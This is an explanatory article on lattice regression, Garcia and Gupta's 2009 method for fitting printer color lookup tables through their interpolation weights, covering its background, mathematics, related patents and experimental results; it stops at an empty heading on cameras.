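# Lattice regression: how Eric Garcia and Maya Gupta's method for printer color tables became a basis for interpretable models

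## Color tables for printers and Gupta's work on them before 2009

Lattice regression is a method for learning a function from examples when a device will store that function as a table of values. Eric Garcia and Maya Gupta, two electrical engineers at the University of Washington, presented it in their 2009 paper *Lattice Regression*. The table, also called a lattice, holds an output value at each point of a regular grid over the range of the inputs. Each grid point with its stored value is called a node. For an input between nodes, a computer interpolates by taking a weighted average of the values at the surrounding nodes. Garcia and Gupta choose the stored values so that these averages match the examples as closely as possible.

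Garcia and Gupta mainly applied their method to color printing, where engineers had long relied on color tables. Gupta later moved to Google, where her group turned the same kind of table into a machine-learning model whose behavior people can understand and constrain.

### From a wanted color to printer inputs

A consumer printer typically accepts three numbers for every pixel, the amounts of red, green and blue (RGB). The printed color does not change in proportion to these numbers, and it also depends on the ink or toner, the paper and the printing mechanism. Two printers given the same RGB values will usually print different colors. To print a particular color, software needs a description of it that doesn't depend on any device, and a rule for converting that description into RGB values for the printer and paper being used.

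The usual description is CIELAB, or Lab for short, which the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976. It gives a color three coordinates: L for lightness, a for the position between green and red, and b for the position between blue and yellow. Its designers wanted equal distances in the space to look like equal differences to a human observer. They succeeded only roughly, but well enough that the field measures color error as straight-line distance in Lab, under the name Delta E 76:

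ΔE = √((L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

If someone wants the color (50, 10, 10) and the printer produces (52, 11, 12), the error is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. One rule of thumb is that people begin to notice errors of about that size.

A printer maps RGB to Lab, and anyone can sample that map by printing color patches and measuring them. Color management needs the inverse map, from Lab to RGB, which is harder to put in a table. A table is simple to fill when its grid covers the space an engineer controls. *Three-Dimensional Lookup Table with Interpolation*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Color Technology*, describes making one color patch for each node and entering the measured result in the table. For the inverse map, the grid covers Lab, but the engineer can only choose RGB values, and the resulting Lab colors rarely fall on a node. Some nodes also lie outside the printer's gamut,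 the range of colors it can produce, so no patch can land on them. The engineer therefore has to estimate the node values from irregularly spaced data.

Garcia and Gupta give further reasons why the estimate is difficult. The inverse map is often highly nonlinear. It is smooth over regions of the color space, but changes in the underlying printing mechanism can introduce jumps. The measurements also contain noise from printer drift and instrument error.

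### Making a profile

For their 2009 experiments, Garcia and Gupta printed a standard test image of 918 color patches spanning the RGB range. They measured each patch with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength. This gave them 918 Lab colors, each paired with the RGB values that had produced it. From these pairs they first learned three one-dimensional tables, one per channel, to correct the printer's gray balance so that equal amounts of red, green and blue print as a neutral gray. Then they learned the three-dimensional table from Lab to RGB. At print time, the three-dimensional table converts the desired Lab color to three numbers, each channel's one-dimensional table corrects its number, and the corrected numbers go to the printer.

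The standard file format for such tables is the ICC profile, which lets software and hardware from different makers share a description of a device. The current version of the International Color Consortium's *ICC.1 v4 Specification* dates from 2022, and the corresponding ISO standard dates from 2025. Almost all platforms and color management programs support the specification.

Color management systems store tables for speed. Real-time color management often requires millions of evaluations a second, and most flexible statistical methods are too slow for that. Gaussian process regression (GPR), a method for fitting smooth functions, has to compare each new input with stored training examples, and a nearest-neighbor method has to search for the neighbors. Reading a table takes the same time however many color patches were used to build it.

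Finding the right place in the table also takes almost no computation. If an input is an 8-bit number and the grid divides its axis into 16 equal intervals, the first four bits identify the interval and the last four give the position inside it, so no comparison or search is needed. For example, 183 is 10110111 in binary, so it lies in interval 11 (counting from zero), seven sixteenths of the way along.

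The memory a table needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 17 nodes per axis, a table with three inputs needs 4,913 nodes, and one with six needs about 24 million. Color has only three inputs, so the table is small enough for printers to use.

### Interpolation weights

The nodes around an input form the corners of a box called a cell. When the input has two dimensions, the cell has four corners. Let s be the input's fractional distance across the cell along the first axis, and t its fractional distance along the second. Bilinear interpolation weights each corner by the product of two factors, one for each axis. The calculation below uses s = 0.3, t = 0.6 and made-up stored values.

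| Corner (first axis, second axis) | Weight | Stored value | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low, low | (1 − s)(1 − t) = 0.28 | 100 | 28.0 |
| high, low | s(1 − t) = 0.12 | 120 | 14.4 |
| low, high | (1 − s)t = 0.42 | 140 | 58.8 |
| high, high | st = 0.18 | 180 | 32.4 |

The weights sum to one and the output is 133.6. Trilinear interpolation extends this to three inputs and eight corners. It uses a third fraction, u, and multiplies each weight above by 1 − u for the near face of the box and by u for the far face. With u = 0.5, the weights on each face are 0.14, 0.06, 0.21 and 0.09. For D inputs, there are 2^D corners, and each weight is a product of D factors.

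The textbook chapter traces the trilinear scheme to a 1974 British patent by Pugsley. Engineers later patented schemes that need less computation because they cut the cell into prisms, pyramids or tetrahedra and read fewer corners. Importantly for lattice regression, the weights in all of these schemes depend only on where the input sits in the cell. For a fixed input, the output is therefore a linear function of the stored values.

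### The two-step method

Most people who built such tables from measurements first fitted a function to the measured pairs, then evaluated it at every node and stored the results. *Optimized Regression for Efficient Function Evaluation*, a 2012 journal paper on lattice regression, describes this as the typical procedure. People outside Gupta's group describe much the same procedure. Artusi (2003) trained a type of neural network on small sets of printed color samples and used it to generate a larger table. For monitors, where a simple matrix can sometimes replace the table, *Customized ICC Display Profile Construction and Concerns* describes fitting a model of the device to measurements and building the table from that model.

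Dividing the work this way is convenient because any regression method can be used in the first step, and it can be designed without considering the table. Research on color tables therefore became largely research on which function to fit, and Gupta's early work was of this kind.

### Maximum entropy and the end use of a grid

Gupta worked on color image processing in industry before she joined the University of Washington in fall 2003. The biography printed with her 2008 talk *Fusing Images for Display* lists her as a research engineer in that field at Ricoh's California Research Center from 1999 to 2003. She finished a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford in 2003. A Sloan Film Summit biography also lists work at Hewlett Packard and AT&T Labs.

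Gupta's first approach to color grids grew out of a method for recognizing speech. That method, from *Maximum Entropy Classification Applied to Speech* (Gupta, Friedlander and Gray, 2000), classifies a new point x by a weighted vote of nearby training points x₁, …, x_k. The weights must be non-negative, sum to one and reconstruct the new point exactly, so that Σ wⱼxⱼ = x. With enough neighbors, many sets of weights meet these conditions, and the method picks the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ wⱼ log wⱼ, which is the most even set the conditions allow.

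On a standard set of vowel recordings, this classifier got 61% of 462 test examples right, matching the best published result in the comparison. A control that gave the same neighbors equal weights got 62%. The standard deviation of these scores was up to 2.33 points, so the careful weighting made no measurable difference on this data. The authors concluded that the choice of neighbors was what mattered, and Gupta's later printer work concentrated on that choice.

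In *Inverting color transforms*, Gupta (2004) applied the weighting to color grids under the name linear interpolation with maximum entropy, or LIME. The method treats each node of the Lab grid as the new point and the measured colors around it as the training points. In preliminary tests, she compared LIME with ordinary linear interpolation, linear regression and ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on steep slopes).

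The more lasting idea in the paper is Gupta's proposal to judge an estimated grid by its end use, which for a printer means sending colors through the finished table and looking at what comes out on paper. The usual test in statistical learning draws training and test examples from the same source and compares predictions with the truth. That test doesn't fit grid estimation, because the measured colors lie off the grid and the estimates are made at its nodes.

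In *Nonparametric supervised learning by linear interpolation with maximum entropy*, Gupta, Gray and Olshen (2006) proved that the method's estimates are consistent, meaning that they approach the right answer as data accumulate, and robust to additive noise. They also showed that ordinary interpolation from a table solves a related maximum entropy problem. In a three-dimensional cell, the eight corner weights have to satisfy only four equations (they sum to one, and they reproduce three coordinates), so infinitely many sets of weights would work. Trilinear weights are the set with the greatest entropy. The weights can be treated as probabilities for three coin flips with fixed odds. Entropy is greatest when the flips are independent, and independence gives the products in the table above. Garcia and Gupta cite this result in 2009 as one reason for using that scheme.

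### Enclosing neighborhoods

By 2007 Gupta's group had turned to local linear regression, which earlier studies had found to work better than other methods for color tables. For each node g, the method takes a neighborhood of measured samples, fits a plane to them by least squares, minimizing Σ (yⱼ − β₀ − βᵀxⱼ)² over the neighbors, and stores β₀ + βᵀg at the node. It fits a separate plane for each of the three output channels. Chin, Garcia and Gupta (2007) wrote in *Color Management of Printers by Regression over Enclosing Neighborhoods* that nobody had settled how to define the neighborhood. Too few neighbors can give a wildly tilted plane, while too many smooth away real features of the printer. The common practice was to use one number of neighbors for the whole color space, chosen by cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the data and testing on it).

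The group let the number of neighbors vary and required them to surround the node. An enclosing neighborhood is a set of samples whose convex hull, the smallest convex shape around them, contains the node whenever the data make this possible. In *Adaptive Local Linear Regression With Application to Printer Color Management*, Gupta, Garcia and Chin (2008) proved that, under some assumptions, such neighborhoods bound the variance of the estimate.

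A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose a line passes through two noisy measurements, at x = 1 and x = 2, each with noise variance σ². Between the two points, the variance of the line's value never exceeds σ², and halfway, where the line averages the two measurements, it is σ²/2. At x = 0, the line gives twice the first measurement minus the second, so the variance is 5σ², and it keeps growing with distance from the data.

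The paper describes several ways to build an enclosing neighborhood. One uses the node's natural neighbors. If space is divided into regions according to which point is closest, these are the samples whose regions touch the node's region. An "inclusive" variant adds every sample nearer to the node than its farthest natural neighbor. The simplest method, enclosing k-NN, takes the nearest samples in order until they surround the node. None of these methods requires cross-validation.

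Gupta and colleagues used these neighborhoods with local linear regression to estimate color-management tables, and reported significant reductions in error. They thought the idea was also promising for other local learning problems, depending on how dense the training samples are.

### Learning a color effect from twenty examples

In 2008 Gupta also applied these neighborhoods to a harder version of the problem. Designers sometimes want a custom color effect, such as making a photograph look as if it had been taken at sunset. They can specify it with about 20 before-and-after color pairs, compared with hundreds for a printer profile, and software must fill a whole ICC table from them. The test effects included lighting changes, an imitation of the old two-color Cinecolor film process built from 16 colors, and a mapping of all non-gray colors to the University of Washington's purple and gold.

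Twenty pairs leave most of the color space empty, which exposed a weakness of interpolative methods such as LIME. These methods take a weighted average with non-negative weights, which always stays within the range of the values averaged, so they clip colors outside the region of the examples to its edge. Local linear regression can continue a trend beyond the data, so at least the outer nodes needed it.

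The other lesson, from mock-ups of how designers would work, was that they wanted to fine-tune one region of the color space without disturbing the rest. A local method allows this because changing one example affects only the nodes that have it as a neighbor. With a neural network fitted to all the data at once, changing one example can affect colors anywhere in the space.

The images also showed that a small error can be misleading. Planes through the four nearest neighbors reproduced the designers' own pairs very closely but left what looked like gray mold on a red sweater in one test photograph. Using all the examples but one never produced such artifacts, but it smoothed the purple-and-gold effect so much that white shirts no longer came out white. A small enclosing neighborhood combined with ridge regression gave the best compromise. Gupta measured the numerical errors on the same pairs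 she had used to build the tables, which favors overfitting, so the photographs are better evidence.

### Errors between the nodes

All of this work aimed to improve the values at the nodes. But the colors to be printed seldom fall exactly on a node, so the printer has to average the values at nearby nodes, and that average can be wrong even when those values are correct.

A Kodak patent, *Color image reproduction apparatus having a digitally operated look-up table* (D'Errico, 1991), had already shown this with the function y = x³ and a table with nodes at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the table holds the exact cubes, the interpolated output is too high everywhere between nodes, because a straight line between two points on this curve runs above it. At x = 0.5 the table returns 0.140, while the true value is 0.125. D'Errico treated the node values as unknowns and solved for them by least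 squares, so that the interpolated outputs fit a set of sample points. With ten samples, the value at 0.4 drops from 0.064 to 0.058 and the value at 0.6 drops from 0.216 to 0.207. The output at 0.5 becomes 0.133, which halves the error there, but the values at the nodes are now slightly off.

Both the problem and the idea of adjusting the table to compensate were known before 2009. Garcia and Gupta cite two earlier procedures, by Tobler in geography (1979) and Bala in color management (1997), that start from a finished table and correct it step by step. D'Errico's direct calculation works only if the samples determine the value at every node. A color profile commonly has about 10,000 nodes, so 918 patches are too few, and infinitely many tables would fit the measurements equally well.

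Local linear regression avoids this problem because it gives every node a value, even when there are few patches. But it takes each node's value from a separate plane, fitted to that node's neighbors. The printer then averages the values of eight nodes, which may come from up to eight different planes, and the fitting doesn't compare that average with the colors measured on the page. Gupta had argued in 2004 that a grid should be judged by its end use, but in 2008 her group still filled the table without accounting for the interpolation that would follow.

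## Fitting the table to the data directly

Garcia and Gupta's 2009 method treats the values stored at the table's nodes as the unknowns. Since the interpolated output is linear in those values, matching it to the measurements is an ordinary linear least-squares problem. The method solves for all the nodes together, without first fitting another function.

### The interpolation error

Garcia and Gupta use three matrices to state the problem. The table has D inputs, p outputs and m nodes, and there are n training samples.

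- B holds the unknown node values, with one row per output and one column per node.
- Y holds the measured outputs, with one row per output and one column per sample.
- W holds the interpolation weights, with one row per node and one column per sample. Each column contains the 2^D corner weights of the cell around that sample, and zeros everywhere else.

The product BW gives the table's outputs at the samples, so the interpolation error is the sum of the squared entries of BW − Y. For a printer table with 17 nodes per axis and 918 patches, B is 3 × 4,913, W is 4,913 × 918 and Y is 3 × 918. Each column of W has eight nonzero entries.

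A different interpolation scheme changes only the entries of W. The fitted table depends on those entries, so a table fitted with trilinear weights is generally not the best one for software that cuts cells into tetrahedra.

The objective accounts for the interpolation, but it still doesn't measure error in the printed color, which is what users care about. The outputs in Y are RGB values, so the fit minimizes error in the printer's inputs. An RGB error of a given size can produce a large color difference in one part of the space and a small one in another.

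### A table with two nodes

A small example shows how the fitted values differ from those of the two-step method. Suppose the true function is y = x², the table has nodes only at x = 0 and x = 1, and the data are the exact samples (0, 0), (0.5, 0.25) and (1, 1). Between the nodes, the table returns the straight line (1 − x)b₀ + xb₁.

Suppose the first step of the two-step method recovers x² perfectly. The second step then stores the function's values at the two ends, 0 and 1. The table is correct there, but at the midpoint it returns 0.5 instead of 0.25, a squared error of 1/16.

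Lattice regression without penalties minimizes

b₀² + ((b₀ + b₁)/2 − 1/4)² + (b₁ − 1)²

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 10b₀ + 2b₁ = 1 and 2b₀ + 10b₁ = 9, so b₀ = −1/12 and b₁ = 11/12. The table is now 1/12 too low at each end and 1/6 too high in the middle, and the squared errors add up to 1/24.

Even when the function is known exactly, the two-step method doesn't produce the best table, because its error comes from the second step. With unlimited data spread evenly over the interval, lattice regression would store −1/6 and 5/6, and its mean squared error would be a sixth of the two-step method's. For this function, that ratio stays the same however fine the grid is, but halving the node spacing divides both errors by 16. So on a fine enough grid, measurement noise matters more than the difference between the methods.

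Garcia and Gupta also penalize differences between the values stored at adjacent nodes, with a weight α. With α = 0.1, the example's objective becomes a third of the sum above, plus 0.1(b₁ − b₀)². The stored values are then about 0.104 and 0.729.

| Stored values | At x = 0 | At x = 1 | Summed squared error, three samples | Mean squared error, whole interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-step method | 0 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.033 |
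| Lattice regression, no penalty | −0.083 | 0.917 | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| Lattice regression, α = 0.1 | 0.104 | 0.729 | 0.112 | 0.024 |
| Best possible table | −0.167 | 0.833 | 0.063 | 0.006 |

The penalty makes the fit worse here. It reduces the line's slope from 1 to 0.625 and raises the error at the three samples above that of the two-step method. The samples contain no noise and determine both nodes, so the fit doesn't need a penalty.

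### Nodes that the samples don't reach

Color profiles are very different, because 918 patches can't determine 10,000 nodes. Each patch involves eight nodes, so the patches involve at most 7,344 in total, and the other 2,656 or more have no effect on the interpolation error. Many of the nodes involved affect the output at only one or two patches, and fitting those patches exactly would copy the measurement noise into the table.

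Garcia and Gupta therefore minimize a sum of three terms:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖BW(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖² + α · tr(BLBᵀ) + (γ/m) Σⱼ ‖bⱼ − F(aⱼ)‖²

Here W(xᵢ) is the column of W for sample i, bⱼ is the stored value at node j, aⱼ is that node's position, and F is a function that roughly follows the data. Garcia and Gupta (2009) presented the same three goals to color engineers in *Building Accurate and Smooth ICC Profiles by Lattice Regression*: a close fit after interpolation, smooth transitions between neighboring nodes, and a steady overall trend.

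The second term is the Laplacian penalty. L is a version of the graph Laplacian, a standard matrix that describes which points of a network are connected. If the table has e pairs of adjacent nodes, L has each node's number of neighbors divided by e on its diagonal, and −1/e wherever two nodes are adjacent. The expression tr(BLBᵀ) equals the average squared difference between the values at adjacent nodes, summed over the outputs.

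This term gives every node a value. Garcia and Gupta note that it guarantees a unique solution if α is large enough. In exact arithmetic any positive α is enough, because the penalty is zero only when all the nodes have the same value, and a single sample determines that value. The term also reduces the influence of noise, because setting a node's value far from its neighbors' to match one bad measurement increases the penalty.

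The Laplacian penalty handles the edges of the data badly. For a table with nodes at 0, 1, 2 and 3, two samples at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and α = 0.1, the stored values are about 0.06, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.94. The data rise steadily, but the table goes flat where they end, because any further rise would increase the penalty without improving the fit to the samples. Garcia and Gupta describe the result as a clipped function, the same fault that Gupta had found in averaging methods in 2008.

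The third term, the global bias, fixes this by pulling every node toward F, with a weight γ. In the example, F could be the straight line through the two samples, which would pull the last two nodes toward 2 and 3. F can come from any regression method. Garcia and Gupta tried Gaussian process regression, and also a very coarse table whose only nodes were the corners of the whole grid, fitted by minimizing the interpolation error alone. Lattice regression can therefore still use the output of a two-step method's first step, but the data can override it.

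They chose α and γ by tenfold cross-validation. A numerical search started from α = γ = 1 and stayed between 0.001 and 1,000. On simulated data, the search did as well as trying a fixed grid of settings and was nearly 50% faster.

### Solving for all the nodes at once

All three terms are quadratic in the node values, so the minimum has a closed form. Writing F(A) for the matrix of the global function's values at the nodes, and I for the identity matrix, the best table is

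B\* = ((1/n)YWᵀ + (γ/m)F(A)) · ((1/n)WWᵀ + αL + (γ/m)I)⁻¹

The first factor collects what the samples and the global function contribute to each node. The second describes how the nodes depend on each other. It doesn't involve the measured outputs, so it is the same for red, green and blue, and a computer needs to factor the matrix only once.

The matrix to be inverted is m × m, so 10,000 nodes give it 100 million entries, but nearly all of them are zero. Each entry of WWᵀ corresponds to a pair of nodes and can be nonzero only when a sample lies in a cell that has both as corners. In three dimensions a node shares cells with at most 26 others, so each row has at most 27 nonzero entries (3^D in D dimensions). For 10,000 nodes that is at most 270,000 entries, or about 0.3% of the matrix. Adding the Laplacian creates no new nonzero positions, because it links only adjacent nodes, which already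 share cells.

Garcia and Gupta pointed to sparse Cholesky factorization, which solves such systems without storing or multiplying most of the zeros. Using Matlab on a 2.6 GHz processor, they could solve for about 10,000 nodes in under 20 seconds with less than a gigabyte of memory. They could not solve for about 100,000 nodes. Factoring turns some of the zeros into nonzero numbers, and this gets worse as a three-dimensional grid grows. With a good ordering of the nodes, solving for ten times as many takes roughly 20 times the memory and 100 times the computation.

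This was not a problem for color printing, because the engineer solves the system once, when making the profile, and the printer then reads the finished table like any other. But the size limit ruled out fine grids over more inputs, since a table with four inputs and 17 nodes per axis has 83,521 nodes.

### Earlier repairs, step by step

Waldo Tobler and Thyagarajan Balasubramanian, also known as Bala, had already reduced the error after interpolation by correcting finished tables. Tobler, a geographer at the University of California, Santa Barbara, described his method in an article called *Lattice Tuning*. Bala's procedure appears in a Xerox patent under his full name.

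Balasubramanian, in *Iterative technique for refining color correction look-up tables*, begins with about 1,000 printed patches and a table of 16 × 16 × 16 nodes. He fills each node with a weighted average of all the patches, where a patch's weight falls with the fourth power of its distance from the node. He then puts the measured colors back through the table. Because of the interpolation, the table doesn't return exactly the printer inputs that produced those colors, and he records the difference at each patch. He spreads these differences to the nodes with the same kind of distance weighting, adds them to the stored values, and repeats. The procedure stops when the differences fall within a tolerance or after a fixed number of rounds, such as three. Its main attraction was that it needs no new patches, which are slow and expensive to print and measure.

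The weakness of this procedure is that it shares out corrections by distance, although the effect of a correction depends on the interpolation weights. In the two-node example, a table that starts at 0 and 1 has an error only at the midpoint. Each node also has a sample exactly on it, at distance zero, which takes all of the weight in that node's correction. Those samples have zero error, so the procedure changes nothing and leaves the squared error at 1/16, although a table with an error of 1/24 exists. Real patches seldom fall on nodes, so the procedure would normally make some progress. Still, it doesn't minimize any stated quantity, and its final table depends on the starting table and the number of rounds. Lattice regression, by contrast, has a single best table for given data, penalties and weights.

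### Splines and kernel methods

Mathematically, lattice regression belongs to older families of methods, including splines. With one input, a table read by linear interpolation is a linear spline, a chain of straight pieces joined at fixed points called knots. In *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015) describe lattice regression as a spline method with knots on a regular grid.

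They also describe it as a kernel method. Such methods map an input to new features and fit a linear function of them. In lattice regression, the features are the interpolation weights, φ(x), which are zero except at the corners of the cell containing x. If θ lists the stored values for one output, the model is f(x) = θᵀφ(x), the same weighted sum as before.

Lattice regression starts with the grid and interpolation rule that the device will use, and fits the data within that form. A smoothing spline or a Gaussian process takes its form from the training data, so an engineer who wants a fast device must then copy the result into a table, as in the two-step method. Gupta and Cotter's group note that smoother interpolation, such as cubic splines, might be slightly more accurate. It also takes more computation, and each stored value no longer has a simple local effect on the output.

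### The thin-plate penalty

The Laplacian and the global bias partly work against each other. One pulls the table toward a constant, and the other has to restore the trend that this removes. Garcia and Gupta (2010), in *Optimized Construction of ICC Profiles by Lattice Regression*, replaced both with a single penalty on bending, the thin-plate regularizer. Its name comes from the energy needed to bend a thin sheet of metal. For a function of two inputs, this is the integral of

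(∂²f/∂x²)² + 2(∂²f/∂x∂y)² + (∂²f/∂y²)²

All the second derivatives of a flat sheet are zero, even if the sheet is tilted. The penalty is therefore zero for a straight trend, however steep, and is positive only when the slope changes.

On a grid, the simplest counterpart of a second derivative is the second difference, bᵢ₊₁ − 2bᵢ + bᵢ₋₁, for three nodes in a row. Stored values of 0, 1 and 2 give a second difference of zero, while 0, 1 and 4 give 2. The Laplacian penalty is positive for both sets of values. *Optimized Regression for Efficient Function Evaluation* presents the 2012 version of the penalty in this second-difference form. In the earlier table with four nodes and two samples, values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 fit both samples exactly and have second differences of zero, so they are the solution whatever the weight of the second-difference penalty.

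A single term can therefore both smooth the table and fill in the nodes that have no samples nearby, by continuing the trend instead of flattening it. The engineer then has only one weight to choose and no separate global function to fit. Garcia and Gupta found that this term gave similar accuracy to the more complicated pair of penalties on an inkjet and a laser printer.

The thin-plate and second-difference penalties differ when there is more than one input. The function f = xy is straight along both axes, so its second differences along them are zero, but its surface twists, and the middle term of the thin-plate integral penalizes that twist. A surface made by bilinear interpolation has creases between cells and no curvature along the axes inside them, so the integral has to use a smoother interpolation of the same nodes. In *Nonuniform Lattice Regression for Modeling the Camera Imaging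 Pipeline*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2012) use tricubic interpolation for the integral and linear interpolation to read values from the table. The penalty takes the form bᵀKb, where b lists the node values and K depends only on the grid and the smoother interpolation. The solution keeps its closed form, with a multiple of K in place of the two earlier penalties.

Smoothing splines already used penalties of this kind. With one input, a smoothing spline minimizes squared error plus a multiple of the integral of f″(x)². *The Reconstruction Approach* (2018) replaces that integral with a sum of squared second differences and describes the result as a discrete approximation to the smoothing spline.

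D'Errico had also used the idea for color tables about 20 years earlier. The least-squares fit in his first Kodak patent could fail if the samples left some nodes uncovered, even when there were more samples than nodes. His follow-up, *Color image reproduction apparatus having a least squares look-up table* (1990), adds the squared second derivative at the interior nodes, with a weight that controls the smoothing. The 2009 paper doesn't cite either patent. Fitting a table through its interpolation weights and using second differences to fill the gaps therefore both predate Garcia and Gupta's work. They contributed the Laplacian and global-bias version, a general statement of the problem as regularized regression, and comparisons with strong regression methods.

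Ordinary engineering software can do a closely related calculation. D'Errico's *Surface Fitting using gridfit* is a MATLAB program that fits a smoothed surface over a complete grid and extends it into the corners. Nicholson's *regularizeNd* generalizes the approach to any number of inputs and has a smoothness setting that trades a closer fit for a smoother table.

Continuing a straight trend is also risky, because a small error in slope causes larger errors farther from the data and can push the stored values outside the range a device accepts. Lin and colleagues had this problem with camera colors, where samples were rare near the highly saturated edges of the input space. They added a term that pulls the table's output toward 0 at the origin and each channel toward 1 on the face where that channel's input is at its maximum. They also added a smoothness term that they call first-order, although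 it compares each node with a weighted average of its two neighbors, which amounts to another second difference.

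## What the experiments showed

Garcia and Gupta tested lattice regression on simulated functions, rainfall measurements and two printers. In every test they compared it with two uses of Gaussian process regression (GPR). Direct GPR computes each output from the fitted function, without a table. The GPR-filled table applies the two-step method to the same function.

They also ran three versions of lattice regression in each test. One used the GPR function as the global bias, another used the corner-only table as a crude bias, and the last used no bias.

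### Simulated functions

Garcia and Gupta built each simulated function by adding smooth curves, one for each input. They made each curve by fitting a spline to ten random points, then rescaled the sum to run from 0 to 100. They generated 100 functions with two inputs and 100 with three. For each number of inputs, they tried training sets of 50 and 1,000 samples and grids with 5, 9 and 17 nodes per axis, for a total of 12 settings. They measured the error at 10,000 new points.

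Garcia and Gupta found that lattice regression with the GPR bias beat the GPR-filled table in all 12 settings, especially when samples were sparse. It also beat direct GPR in three settings, by a small average amount. In seven settings, all with coarser grids, lattice regression did at least as well without a bias as with the GPR bias. These comparisons use a significance test of whether one method had consistently lower errors across the 100 functions, so one method can beat another by only a small margin.

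The functions are simpler than a printer's color map. Each input has the same effect whatever the other inputs are, while in a printer the effect of one ink depends on the others. The paper also doesn't mention any noise in the samples.

### Swiss rainfall

The rainfall data cover 467 sites in Switzerland. Garcia and Gupta trained on 100 randomly chosen sites and predicted rainfall at the other 367, using tables with 5, 9, 17, 33 and 65 nodes per axis. Lattice regression with the GPR bias had a lower overall error than the GPR-filled table at all five sizes, but at four of them the errors at individual sites were not significantly lower.

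At four of the five sizes here, lattice regression with the crude bias or no bias had consistently lower errors than both the GPR-filled table and lattice regression with the GPR bias. With 17 or more nodes per axis, lattice regression was better than direct GPR or not significantly worse.

The largest table has 4,225 nodes, and interpolating at 100 samples uses at most 400 of them, so the penalties determine most of the stored values. Garcia and Gupta call this test cursory, and it uses only one split of one dataset.

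### Two printers

Garcia and Gupta used a Samsung CLP-300 laser printer and an HP Photosmart D7260 inkjet, and built the tables for each from 918 measured patches. For test colors, they printed 918 new random RGB values and measured the results in Lab, which ensured that the printer could produce every test color. Each method converted these Lab colors back to RGB. Garcia and Gupta then printed the resulting RGB values, measured them, and computed the Delta E 76 error from the test colors. They also tested a ridge-penalized version of their group's 2008 method, local regression over enclosing neighborhoods.

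| Method | Samsung mean | Samsung 95th percentile | Samsung maximum | HP mean | HP 95th percentile | HP maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table filled by local ridge regression | 4.59 | 9.80 | 14.59 | 3.34 | 7.70 | 14.77 |
| Direct GPR, no table | 4.54 | 9.33 | 17.36 | 2.79 | 6.36 | 11.08 |
| GPR-filled table | 4.54 | 9.62 | 15.95 | 2.76 | 6.36 | 11.79 |
| Lattice regression, GPR bias | 4.31 | 9.08 | 15.11 | 2.53 | 5.96 | 10.25 |
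| Lattice regression, crude bias | 4.14 | 8.39 | 15.59 | 2.34 | 5.89 | 12.48 |
| Lattice regression, no bias | 4.08 | 8.00 | 17.45 | 2.07 | 4.89 | 10.51 |

All three versions of lattice regression had significantly lower errors than the other methods on both printers. The paper's claim of a reduction of "as much as 25%" comes from the HP, where the mean error was 2.76 with the GPR-filled table and 2.07 with lattice regression without a bias. On the Samsung, the mean fell from 4.54 to 4.08, or about 10%. With the GPR bias, the reductions were about 8% on the HP and 5% on the Samsung.

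As a rule of thumb, people notice color errors of about 3, so the average HP color was already acceptable with the GPR-filled table. The improvement from lattice regression matters more for colors with larger errors, since the 95th-percentile error on that printer fell from 6.36 to 4.89.

Lattice regression didn't always reduce the maximum error. On the Samsung, the version without a bias had the largest maximum error of any method, and the 2008 method had the smallest. The maximum depends on only one of 918 colors, so it is a weak basis for ranking methods. Still, someone who needs every color to be close would have no reason to prefer the version without a bias on that printer.

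### Why a table beat direct GPR

Garcia and Gupta had expected the table to save time, and were surprised that it was also more accurate than direct GPR. They suggest that GPR sometimes extrapolates too far, and that interpolating from a table restrains the estimates. The rainfall data give this explanation some support. The true values at the test sites ranged from 0 to 517. Direct GPR's predictions ranged from 1 to 552, and lattice regression's from 3 to 521.

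The printer results fit this explanation less well. The GPR-filled table also interpolates, yet it was hardly better than direct GPR on the HP (2.76 against 2.79) and no better on the Samsung, so interpolation alone can't explain the gain. Occasional large overshoots should mainly affect the worst colors, but lattice regression without a bias also reduced the median error, from 2.45 to 1.75 on the HP and from 4.22 to 3.72 on the Samsung.

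GPR may have done worse partly because it had a single length scale, which amounts to assuming that the function is about equally smooth everywhere. A printer's inverse map bends sharply in some regions and hardly at all in others, and a table can follow such changes because nearby patches largely determine each node. Tuning may also have mattered. Garcia and Gupta chose lattice regression's weights by cross-validation, which tests predictions directly, but set GPR's parameters by maximizing the probability of the training data under the model. They didn't test these possibilities separately. Lattice regression beat this version of GPR, but a more flexible one might have done better.

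They had also expected an accurate global bias to help more than a crude one. On the Samsung, the choice of bias made no significant difference, and on the HP, using no bias worked best. One likely reason is that the bias mainly extends the table beyond the data, while the test points came mostly from the interior. That explains why the bias didn't help, but not why it made results worse on the HP. The search over settings could have chosen a very weak bias, so it apparently chose a stronger one than was best for the test colors.

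Garcia and Gupta acknowledge that they did not directly test extrapolation. This matters for printing because photographs often contain colors outside the printer's gamut, and the table must still return a value for them. They also tested only two printers and compared lattice regression only with GPR and their own earlier method. They did not compare it with a neural network, a smoothing spline, or the step-by-step corrections of Tobler or Balasubramanian.

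### Smoothness and omnidirectional images

A table can be accurate on most patches and still turn a gradual change in color, such as in a clear sky, into visible bands. Garcia and Gupta therefore tested smoothness as well as accuracy in their 2009 paper for color engineers. In 2010, they found that lattice regression, with either the thin-plate penalty or the older pair of penalties, could produce significantly more accurate and smoother results than a locally linear method.

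*Optimized Regression for Efficient Function Evaluation*, which Garcia and Gupta wrote with Raman Arora, added a task unrelated to color conversion, the super-resolution of omnidirectional images for visual homing. Super-resolution combines several coarse images into a finer one. An omnidirectional camera records the view in all directions at once. In visual homing, a robot returns to a place by comparing its current view with an image taken there.

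The pixels of the coarse images do not line up on one regular grid, so lattice regression can treat them as scattered samples, with image positions as the inputs instead of colors. Gupta (2012), in *Efficient Regression for Computational Photography*, presented both tasks as problems in which a computer must quickly evaluate a function of only a few inputs. *Optimized Regression for Efficient Function Evaluation* reports that the method was effective for both.

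### Cameras and unevenly spaced nodes

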